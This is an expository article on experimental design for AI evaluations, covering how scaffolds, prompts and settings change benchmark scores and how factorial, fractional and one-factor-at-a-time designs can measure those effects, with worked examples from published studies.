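# Experimental design for evaluating AI systems across many configurations

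## Configurations, factors and the question being asked

An evaluation of an AI system runs a model on a collection of tasks and scores the results. The score is usually reported under the model's name, but it can also change with the model's instructions, its tools, the limit on how much text it may produce, and the program that passes it information and carries out its actions. Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with which combinations of such choices to test, and how many times, when testing all of them would cost too much.

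*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the programs that people build around models and gathers published results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults in which hidden tests check each repair. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, repaired 23.2% of the faults inside a program called SWE-agent and 38.8% inside another called Agentless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 had a narrower range, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

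These ranges need careful reading. The 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the two higher figures to Opus 4.5, so that row compares two models as well as three programs. The lowest Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry is dated June 2024, while the other entries, where the notes date them, use a snapshot from October. Without that one entry, the twenty-point range shrinks to under five points. Guo and colleagues warn against reading the table as a controlled experiment, because reasoning settings and retry limits also differ from row to row. Something around the model probably moved the scores, but identifying it requires a planned comparison rather than a table like this one.

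### The basic terms

The program around a model is its *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, gives a formal definition with three procedures. The first selects what the model sees at each turn (instructions, tool descriptions, history). The second executes the model's actions and updates the record, including any checks on its output. The third ends the attempt.

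So a scaffold is a bundle of smaller decisions, and two scaffolds can differ in ways nobody thought to check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another coding benchmark, reports that two of its three scaffolds gave the model a different copy of Node, a common programming tool, from the one the grader used. The mismatch crashed the grader, and 13 attempts were lost.

A *configuration* is one complete set of choices for the prompt, scaffold, tools and settings under which a model takes a test. A scaffold such as Agentless is only part of a configuration, which also needs values for the prompt, the token limit and everything else. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also count the model and the task set as part of the configuration. The definition here excludes both, which makes it easier to discuss two models under the same configuration, as evaluators often need to do. A *trial* is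 one attempt at one task under one configuration.

A *factor* is something the evaluator varies, and a *level* is one value it takes. For example, Agentless is a level of the factor "scaffold". In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a guide for American military testers, O'Brien (2025) adds that testers cannot control some factors but can still observe and record them.

The remaining two terms describe what factors do to scores. A *main effect* is the average change in score when one factor changes, taken over the levels of the others. An *interaction* is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An experiment by Liu and Han gives numbers to try this on. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks they switched off "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, for a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its pass rate fell by 11 points in the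 scaffold mini-SWE-agent, but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and by 3.4 in OpenCode. The main effect of switching off thinking, over these three scaffolds, is

(−11 + 2.2 + 3.4) / 3 = −1.8 points.

No scaffold showed an effect close to the average of −1.8 points. The interactions, measured as deviations from that average, were −9.2 points for mini-SWE-agent, +4.0 for Claude Code and +5.2 for OpenCode. An evaluator would conclude that thinking matters a great deal for this model after testing only in mini-SWE-agent, but that it does slight harm after testing only in OpenCode.

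That example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence, because it covers only 45 tasks. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two single runs on those tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Their results on 445 other tasks are stronger evidence. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed both other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same tasks, it was within 2 points of both. The likely cause is that when a response hit the model's length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. As a result, 34 of OpenCode's trials ended at the limit, and all but one of those failed. A model that writes shorter responses would avoid this problem.

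The same study also gives good reason to distrust large claims about scaffolds. Liu and Han found that, on the 45 hard tasks, rerunning an unchanged configuration flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and swapping the scaffold also flipped 13%. They cite earlier work in which scores from ten reruns of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. GPT-4o's 15.6-point gap is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the 4.4-point gap between the Opus figures could be entirely due to chance.

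A scaffold can also interact with a numerical setting. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a scaffold that shortens old results brought large gains when the model had little room for its working history. With ample room, it made little difference on two standard benchmarks. Token use can also depend on the combination of scaffold and model. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

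### A running example, and the kinds of choice in it

In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator wants to test a coding model on 100 tasks. She has four prompt templates and three scaffolds, A, B and C, and she can turn tools on or off. Temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, runs from 0 to 1. The token budget for a trial runs from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Only scaffold C has a memory threshold, which is the share of the model's available context that may fill up before the scaffold condenses the older part.

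These choices look alike on a settings page, yet they need quite different treatment.

Scaffold and prompt template are *unordered* factors. No level lies between two others, so good results from scaffolds A and C are no basis for guessing how B will do. The evaluator has to test every level she wants to draw conclusions about, though not in every combination. An on/off factor, such as tool access, is the smallest case, with only two levels.

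*Ordered* choices can be ranked, but the distances between them are unknown. The usual example is reasoning effort, which many models offer as low, medium or high. An evaluator can reasonably look for a trend across these levels. But fitting a straight line through levels numbered 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high, which may be false.

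Temperature and token budget are *continuous*, but the evaluator can test only a few values of each because neighbouring values usually score alike. A result at temperature 0.5, for example, carries information about 0.45. She must still choose which values to test. Five evenly spaced token budgets would be 10,000, 257,500, 505,000, 752,500 and 1,000,000, which leaves almost the whole range of small budgets untested. Spacing by ratio gives roughly 10,000, 32,000, 100,000, 320,000 and 1,000,000. This is nearly always better for token budgets, since an extra 20,000 tokens can make the difference for a trial that has 10,000 but will rarely matter to one that has 900,000. With any spacing, the score may still jump between tested values. If a task needs 50,000 tokens to finish at all, the score does not climb smoothly as the budget approaches that point.

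The memory threshold is a *conditional parameter* because it exists only when the scaffold is C. Its main effect over all three scaffolds is undefined, since A and B have no threshold to vary. Reasoning effort can also be conditional. Liu and Han could set it for only two of the seven models they ran through all three scaffolds, because the other five did not offer the setting.

The wording of a prompt is *open-ended* text. The four templates are a small selection from a set too large to list, and the same is true of scaffold code. In a test, the evaluator can treat the templates as four unordered levels, but her results then apply only to those four unless she drew them by some rule from a wider collection.

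Now the count. Suppose she takes five levels of each continuous setting and tests every combination. Scaffolds A and B give

4 prompts × 2 scaffolds × 2 tool settings × 5 temperatures × 5 budgets = 400 configurations.

Scaffold C has the memory threshold as well, so it gives

4 × 1 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 configurations.

The grid has 1,400 configurations. Multiplying all the levels together without regard to the condition gives 3,000, but 1,600 of those are duplicates that differ only in a setting A and B do not have. With 100 tasks and three repeats of each, the grid requires 420,000 trials. If every trial used up its budget, at the ratio spacing above, the total would be about 120 billion tokens. This is a small example, with one model, four prompts and no choice of reasoning effort. O'Brien similarly observes that even for a simple system that answers questions from a set of documents,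 a short list of factor categories soon yields more factors than anyone can test.

### Four questions that need different designs

An evaluator will have to leave most of the grid of configurations untested. Which ones she can skip depends on what she wants to know, and evaluators are often vague about this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that readers treat the same score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress on a benchmark, and a forecast of how a deployed agent will perform. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Neither figure is wrong, but a single figure cannot support all three readings.

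When searching over configurations, it helps to separate four questions. Let s(c) denote the share of tasks the model would solve under configuration c if it were run enough times to average out chance.

**What is the average score over a declared space?** A declared space is a set of configurations together with a rule for sampling them. The rule gives each configuration a weight w(c), and the target is the weighted average score, the sum of w(c) × s(c). People tend to forget the weights, but they can change the average a good deal. If the evaluator samples evenly from her 1,400 grid points, scaffold C gets 71% of the weight, because its extra setting gives it 1,000 of the points. If she samples the scaffold first and its settings afterwards, C gets a third. She therefore has to state the rule. A random sample of many configurations, with a few trials on each, suits this question. A search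 that moves towards high-scoring configurations would bias the average unless she corrected for it.

**What is the best score the model can reach?** This is the largest s(c) in the space. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, uses a version of it called maximum performance, which is the model's highest score over a fixed set of prompts. The best score matters far more than the average for judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack, since an attacker will not pick a configuration at random. Evaluators looking for it should run most of their trials on configurations whose scores look promising, though an untested configuration might still do better. The top score among many noisy ones is also partly due to luck, so the winning configuration needs a fresh test on held-out tasks, which were not used in the search.

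The choice between average and maximum can change how models rank. *State of What Art?* (2024) applied both measures to 16 models, using many paraphrases of each instruction. On most tasks, the top three models under the original wording differed from the top three under either measure, and the two measures also ranked the models differently. Those models are old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

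**Which model is better?** A ranking depends more on the differences between models than on their absolute scores. If a clumsy prompt lowered every model's score by five points, the order would stay the same. The order can change when model and configuration interact, meaning that a configuration helps some models more than others. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of four models on compliance with banking rules, qwen3.8-flash-next came first in a scaffold with a reviewing step (93.6% of cases correct) and last in one where it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it (82.1%). Each model was tested on 156 cases in each scaffold, the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and the test for an interaction did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). The paper presents the result as a warning about testing in a single scaffold, which seems appropriate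 for evidence this uncertain. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports rank reversals within a benchmark. The evaluator should run all the models on the same tasks across several configurations and check whether the order holds.

**How well will one deployed system do?** A company that has already built its product has only one configuration to test, and searching the other 1,399 would waste money. O'Brien advises holding the system fixed during a test and repeating the test whenever the system changes. Users still introduce variation through typing errors, jargon and questions that rest on false assumptions, so these become the factors. Scores from other tests are a poor substitute. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied across the three benchmarks, and only Kimi did best in the same scaffold on all of them.

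Suppose the evaluator in the running example is limited to 6,000 trials instead of 420,000. The table gives one plausible way to allocate them for each question. The figures are rough and, like the example, invented.

| Question | One way to spend 6,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Average over the declared space | 300 configurations drawn by the stated rule, 20 randomly chosen tasks each, one attempt per task |
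| Best reachable score | 150 configurations on 20 tasks; the best 20 of them on 60 tasks, twice; the winner on 40 held-out tasks, 15 times |
| Ranking of four models | 15 configurations, the same for every model, on all 100 tasks |
| One deployed system | One configuration on 100 tasks, 60 times, though new tasks would be worth more than the sixtieth repeat |

Data from one row are of limited use for another. The second plan provides almost no information about the average, and the last plan provides none about alternatives.

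### The same settings for every model, or tuned settings

When comparing models, evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same settings or find good settings for each one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000 to run. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

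The argument had started in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% when it retained the reasoning and condensed old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so which company was ahead depended on the settings used for Sol.

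The main argument for identical settings is that if two models differ only in their weights, the evaluator can attribute the gap between their scores to the weights. Identical settings also leave developers less room to favor their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated such favoritism on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the rankings meaningfully. A developer who reports whichever prompt worked best during development distorts the table, even when acting in good faith.

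The case for tuning starts from the fact that identical settings are seldom neutral. Somebody chose them, often with particular models in mind, and when they suit a system badly, a low score measures the bad fit. Part of the ARC-AGI-3 dispute was over whether the official test had used an older interface to OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. Liu and Han cite a starker example, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

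Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested how much optimising the prompt for each model changes model rankings. They ran an automatic prompt optimiser separately for each of five models on eight datasets and compared the order of the models before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when as many pairs of models agree as disagree. The mean was 0.23, so only about six pairs in ten kept their order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models date from 2024, some may have been nearly level before optimisation, and the researchers didn't repeat the optimisation, so nobody knows how much the order would change between two runs of the same procedure.

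*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful breakdown. It tested six models, also old by now, on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by about 6 points on average and rankings shifted on five of the seven benchmarks. Most of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which lifted the overall average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The elaborate optimisers brought it to 66.3%. On a benchmark of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under the bare prompt. When both were asked for step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet led by 35.3% to 34.2%. That lead is within the margin of error, but a better shared prompt had eliminated the thirteen-point deficit without any tuning for individual models.

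The choice between shared and tuned settings therefore depends on the evaluator's question. Someone who will put a new model into an existing product without reworking the product around it wants scores under shared settings, while someone who plans months of engineering around whichever model wins wants scores under tuned ones. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends always scoring outputs in the same way and choosing how far to standardise prompts and settings according to the goal.

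When tuning is the right choice, the evaluator can still hold the procedure constant. Sadjoli and colleagues used the same optimiser, with the same limits on effort, for every model. This is not perfectly fair, because a procedure can suit one model better than another (theirs used GPT-4o to criticise every model's prompts), but it does stop one developer from trying five hundred prompts while a rival gets one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, applied a different rule in the July dispute. The Decoder reports that he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, accepting "a potential parity issue" so long as developers report the settings and the cost.

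Nobody defends comparing a result from the adapter with one from the standard harness, but after Astra's release many outlets did so. They set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

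## One-factor-at-a-time sweeps and factorial designs

The simplest planned comparison is a one-factor-at-a-time sweep. The evaluator scores a baseline configuration, changes one factor, scores the result, and restores that factor to its baseline value before changing the next. She then compares each score with the baseline and attributes the difference to the factor she changed.

In the running example, with scaffold A in the baseline, she has three other prompts to try, two other scaffolds, one other tool setting, and four other values each for temperature and token budget. For scaffold C, she has to fix the memory threshold at one value. With the baseline, that makes 15 configurations. On 100 tasks with three repeats, the sweep takes 4,500 trials, while the full grid takes 420,000.

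### What the sweep misses

Suppose she is considering a new scaffold and a larger token budget, and the true scores are these (again invented):

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 40% | 42% |
| New scaffold | 38% | 60% |

Perhaps the new scaffold makes the model write and run its own tests, which exhausts a small budget but improves results with a large one. A sweep tests only three of the four combinations of scaffold and budget. The evaluator sees that the new scaffold lowers the score by two points and the larger budget raises it by two, so she expects the two changes together to score 40% and never tests that combination, which actually scores 60%.

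The *interaction contrast* measures what she missed:

60 − 42 − 38 + 40 = 20 points.

The interaction contrast is 20 points, which is the new scaffold's effect with the large budget (+18) minus its effect with the small one (−2). *Fractional Factorial Experiment Designs To Minimize Configuration Changes in Wind Tunnel Testing* (DeLoach, Cler and Graham, 2002) uses a different convention that halves the contrast, which would give 10 points here. The halved figure matches the deviations in the Liu and Han example, because the scaffold's main effect is +8 and its effects at the two budgets are 10 points above and below that.

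The sweep's other weakness is precision. A full factorial design tests every combination of levels, so three factors with two levels each give eight configurations. Let each measured score carry random error with variance σ². To estimate one main effect, the evaluator averages the four scores at one level, averages the four at the other, and subtracts. The variance of that difference is

σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2.

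She then regroups the same eight scores to estimate the other two effects, each with the same precision.

In a sweep, each effect compares the baseline with one other configuration, and the remaining scores contribute nothing. Measuring every configuration r times gives each effect a variance of 2σ²/r. Reaching σ²/2 takes r = 4, or 16 measurements for four configurations. Measuring the baseline six times and the others three times each gives the same variance with 15 measurements, since 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The sweep's disadvantage grows with the number of factors. DeLoach and colleagues give the variance of any effect in a two-level factorial as 4σ²/N for N measurements, however many factors there are. For an evenly repeated sweep of k factors, the variance is 2(k + 1)σ²/N, so with seven factors the sweep needs four times as many measurements as the factorial to reach the same variance.

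A factorial design also gives some protection against conditions that change during the test. DeLoach and colleagues took eight wind-tunnel measurements and added invented errors to simulate instruments that read too high on the first day and too low on the second. When every first-day run had the canards (small forward wings) off and every second-day run had them on, the apparent effect of the canards went from −0.00007 to −0.00087, more than eight times the acceptable error. When each day had two runs with canards and two without, balanced against the other factors, the estimate was −0.00007 again. An evaluator who tests a hosted model over several days has the same problem, because the provider may change the service partway through.

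### Testing half the combinations

Four two-level factors give 16 configurations, and a half fraction tests eight of them. The factors here are prompt (A), scaffold (B), tools (C) and token budget (D), each with its two levels coded as − and +. These letters label factors, not the three scaffolds of the running example. The evaluator writes out all eight combinations of A, B and C, then sets D in each row to the product of the other three signs. This rule is written D = ABC.

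| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

She estimates an effect by subtracting the average score of the rows marked − in its column from the average of the rows marked +. An interaction's column holds the product of its two factors' signs. The AB and CD columns are identical, so the same calculation applies to the interaction of prompt and scaffold (AB) and the interaction of tools and budget (CD), and its result is the sum of the two. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*, and no analysis of these eight scores can separate them. A result of 10 points could come entirely from AB, entirely from CD, or from any mixture,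 and a result of zero could mean that neither interaction exists or that two large ones cancel.

The rule D = ABC determines all the aliases. A sign multiplied by itself is always +, so multiplying both sides by D shows that ABCD is + in every row. Multiplying that identity by AB gives AB = CD, and multiplying it by A gives A = BCD. Main effects are therefore aliased only with three-factor interactions. The *resolution* of a design is the number of letters in its shortest identity, here four, which statisticians write as IV. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, as happens when seven factors are tested in eight configurations. At resolution V, which five factors can reach in 16 configurations, no main effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with another.

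The evaluator can also choose which interactions share a column. In the table, the interaction between scaffold and budget (BD) shares a column with the one between prompt and tools (AC). If she expects scaffold and budget to interact, she should consider whether prompt and tools might plausibly interact too. If so, she can reassign the letters among the factors.

A half fraction makes sense only if most interactions are small. DeLoach and colleagues report a landing test of a spacecraft model that covered all 64 configurations of six factors. Of the 63 possible effects on the craft's tendency to roll, six stood out from the noise: the main effects of the two control surfaces built to roll the craft, and the interactions of each surface with the landing gear and the speed brake. The four interactions are less certain than they look, because chance alone would put about three of the 61 smaller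 effects outside a 95% interval. But they form a sensible pattern, since both control surfaces interact with the same two parts. This is only one aircraft test, and how sparse the effects are in AI scaffolds is an open question.

When an aliased pair turns out to matter, follow-up runs can separate it. The thorough way is to run the other half of the design, with D = −ABC. The same calculation then yields AB minus CD, so averaging the results from the two halves gives AB, and half their difference gives CD. Another way, which needs fewer runs, is to hold C and D at − and test the four combinations of A and B. Runs 1 and 4 already cover two of these, so only two configurations are new. CD stays constant across the four and drops out, provided three-factor interactions are negligible. The estimate is less precise, and both new scores enter it with a minus sign, so any change in the hosted model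 since the first batch would look like an interaction. Rerunning all four configurations together removes this risk.

### Screening when only a few components fit

Screening means using a small experiment to find the few factors that matter among many. Screening prompt instructions is awkward because too many of them at once confuse the model. If an evaluator has 15 instructions she could add to a prompt, an ordinary factorial would include seven or eight of them in an average run.

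Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, design experiments in which every run has the same small number of active components. In their case study, each prompt uses three of 15 components, and they test 21 of the 455 possible prompts. A computer search swaps components in and out of the prompts until each component appears about equally often (four or five times here) and pairs of components do too. A weight sets how much each kind of balance counts. They tuned this weight with simulations based on a pilot one-factor-at-a-time sweep, which tested the bare prompt and each component alone on 50 problems each.

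For each of nine designs, three of them tuned versions of their own method, they then ran 21 prompts on 200 school mathematics problems each, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. All three tuned designs identified the same two components as harmful: telling the model to define variables and set up equations, and telling it to organise information in a table. Earlier papers had recommended both techniques.

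Next, Xie and colleagues built a "best" and a "worst" prompt from each design's estimates and tried them on new problems, where the bare prompt scored about 83%. The worst prompt lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points in every design except the one whose model had fitted the screening data most closely, out of nine designs in total. The best prompts hardly helped. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and six of the nine prompts gained nothing or lost accuracy. The best prompt from a design drawn at random gained 1.1 points, the same as the one from a tuned design, and the random design's worst prompt was among the most harmful.

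The paper attributes the weak gains to a model already near its ceiling. Another likely reason is that every prompt holds exactly three components, so adding one always means removing another. A positive estimate means that a component did better than the average of the 15, which is easier than doing better than no component, because two strongly harmful components lower the average. Useless components can therefore have positive estimates.

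The comparison between design methods is even weaker evidence. Each method contributed only one design, and the quality of fit is a poor guide because 15 coefficients fitted to 21 scores of pure noise would explain about 70% of the variation. The analysis also covers only main effects. Twenty-one prompts of three components contain at most 63 pairs, so at least 42 of the 105 possible pairs never appeared. Xie and colleagues have a sensible way to eliminate bad instructions with few evaluations, but the case study doesn't establish that it finds good ones.

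### A factorial experiment on GAIA

Factorial experiments that cross scaffolds with models are still fairly rare. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

He crossed three scaffolds with five models. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, it plans the work, carries it out and reviews the result, taking a separate role for each. In planner-then-executor, it writes a plan without any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each of the 15 scaffold-model pairs attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times each, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. These are the Level 2 results, with every broken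 run counted as wrong. The figures in brackets leave out runs affected by a particular software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
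| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A sweep starting from Opus in ReAct would have badly overestimated the score of Haiku with planner-then-executor. It would have shown that switching to planner-then-executor adds 9.7 points and that switching to Haiku subtracts 24.4. Adding both changes to the starting score predicts about 41% for the combination, but the true score was 22.5%.

The headline result is that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. This is the gap between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater for Opus at Level 2, excluding faulty runs. The gap is 14 points in Starace's primary analysis, which counts those runs as wrong. It is also 14 points in a further analysis restricted to questions that every pair completed at least once, but that analysis still counts faulty runs as wrong.

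Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's published software library could not read. Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater to this fault and none in ReAct. Counting the lost runs as wrong is too harsh, since some would have succeeded. Leaving them out is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's context, which happens in long runs, and those probably involve harder questions. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28.

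Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, and all 15 used Anthropic models. Content filters, a limit on PDF pages, and prompts that exceeded the model's context caused the remaining losses.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. Starace acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the scaffold with that of its tools. These comparisons include the 28-point gap and his finding that Planner-Actor-Rater beats ReAct at Level 2 for Anthropic's models but not clearly for the other two providers' models. The search tool used each provider's own service where one was available, so the difference between model families could partly come from the search services.

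Only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor can be compared directly. At Level 2, Haiku scored 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Both differences are larger than chance would plausibly produce, and neither depends on how the faulty runs are treated. Averaged over the five models, the two scaffolds differ by only 2.3 points (65.5% against 63.2%), so a reader who saw only the main effect would conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly matters.

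Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but he reports rejecting this prediction based on his data. Scaffold effects did differ between models in a statistical test. With the faulty runs excluded, the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds at Level 1 were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. At Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28, instead of declining. The rejection therefore rests on the Level 2 results, where the worst scaffold for Sonnet and Opus was ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the Level 2 gaps in the primary analysis were 20 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 4 for Opus, which fits the prediction fairly well. Whether stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold therefore remains an open question.

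One of his other two predictions held. He expected at least one model to have a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1, and Haiku's was 23. He also expected planner-then-executor to do better on questions with attached documents. It did not, though only 16 questions had them.

Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate pair at Level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, while Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20. Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning mode on, but turned it off for all of them because pilot runs suggested the cost would be unpredictable. People who use these models with reasoning on may see different gaps.

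### How much of the variation is the scaffold?

*MedicalHarness* is a larger factorial: five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of everything, or 8,025 trials. A full crossing like this lets the researchers split each average score into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation.

The analysis squares each part, adds up the squares over all runs, and expresses each total as a share of the whole. In a balanced design, the shares sum to 100%. This was done separately for four kinds of task.

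| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Searching long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Mean | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation. The interaction share is probably too high. Each model-scaffold pair's average comes from only three runs, so some models and scaffolds look specially suited to each other by chance. Given the run-to-run variation, chance alone would produce about 6 of the interaction share's 11.9 points, and nearly all of the interaction share on data workflows. Separating the real interaction from chance matters when planning how many repeats to run.

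The shares also depend on which models are compared. When only three of the five were included, the scaffold had a larger main effect than the model on searching long records. The scaffold is likely to account for a larger share among closely matched frontier models than among a mix of strong and weak ones.

No scaffold led in all 20 combinations of model and task type. The leading scaffold was clearly ahead of the runner-up in two of them, and in both it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

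### When a sweep is good enough

*MedicalHarness* investigated why scaffolds differ by running a sweep on a small, purpose-built scaffold. Starting from the full version each time, it switched off one mechanism: the summarising of old history, the running plan, or the direct listing of tools. Without summaries, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05 because the history overflowed the model's input limit, which the logs showed in 67 of 72 trials. Without the plan, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same tasks fell from 0.18 to zero, while Qwen's did not change.

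The best argument for sweeps is that they make failures easier to diagnose. If the score collapses after one change, the evaluator knows which change to investigate and can compare the logs from the two runs. If four things have changed, she first has to work out which of them caused the drop. A configuration that crashes also spoils only one comparison in a sweep, unless it is the baseline, whereas in a small fractional factorial design it affects every estimate, because each estimate uses every score.

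Sweeps also take less work to set up. Three factors take four configurations in a sweep and eight in a full factorial, which matters if each configuration needs days of engineering. When interactions are small, the sweep's effects add up correctly, so the only loss is precision. Someone who runs a single deployed system may not care about interactions, because she only wants to know the effect of a change from the present configuration. But a sweep can't show whether interactions are small. In *MedicalHarness*, for example, a plan might matter more without the summaries, but nobody tested with both off. Testing one extra configuration that combines all the promising changes is a check that takes little work, and it would have found the 60% in the invented example.

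Another remedy is to make the sweep adaptive. In the procedure described in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the experimenter changes one factor at a time, keeps the change if the result improves, reverts it if the result gets worse, and stops once every factor has been tried. Unlike in an ordinary sweep, each new change starts from the best configuration so far.

In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared the adaptive one-factor-at-a-time rule with orthogonal arrays, a family of balanced fractional designs. They simulated both on 66 sets of results from 27 published full factorial experiments in science and engineering, and measured the improvement each delivered. Under some conditions the adaptive rule delivered more improvement on average, even though its estimates are less precise and it explains less about why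 the final configuration works. It does well when measurement error is small compared with the main effects, and it beats a resolution III fraction when interactions are not small, because that design cannot separate them from main effects. In *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, Frey (2008) adds that the rule is very likely to exploit large two-factor interactions.

The result of a sweep can still depend on which factor is tuned first. In the invented example, an evaluator who tries the new scaffold first sees a drop to 38%, goes back, then keeps the larger budget and finishes at 42%. If she tries the budget first, she keeps it, and the new scaffold then takes her to 60%. DeLoach and colleagues found the same effect when they used a model fitted to wind-tunnel data to simulate tuning the angle of a wing flap and the gap behind the wing, one after the other. The gain in lift was 0.0106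 when they started with the angle and 0.0644 when they started with the gap, and changing both together beat either. The engineers had thought an interaction between the two unlikely. DeLoach and colleagues admit that such evidence tends to be anecdotal, because someone who only runs sweeps cannot discover what they missed.

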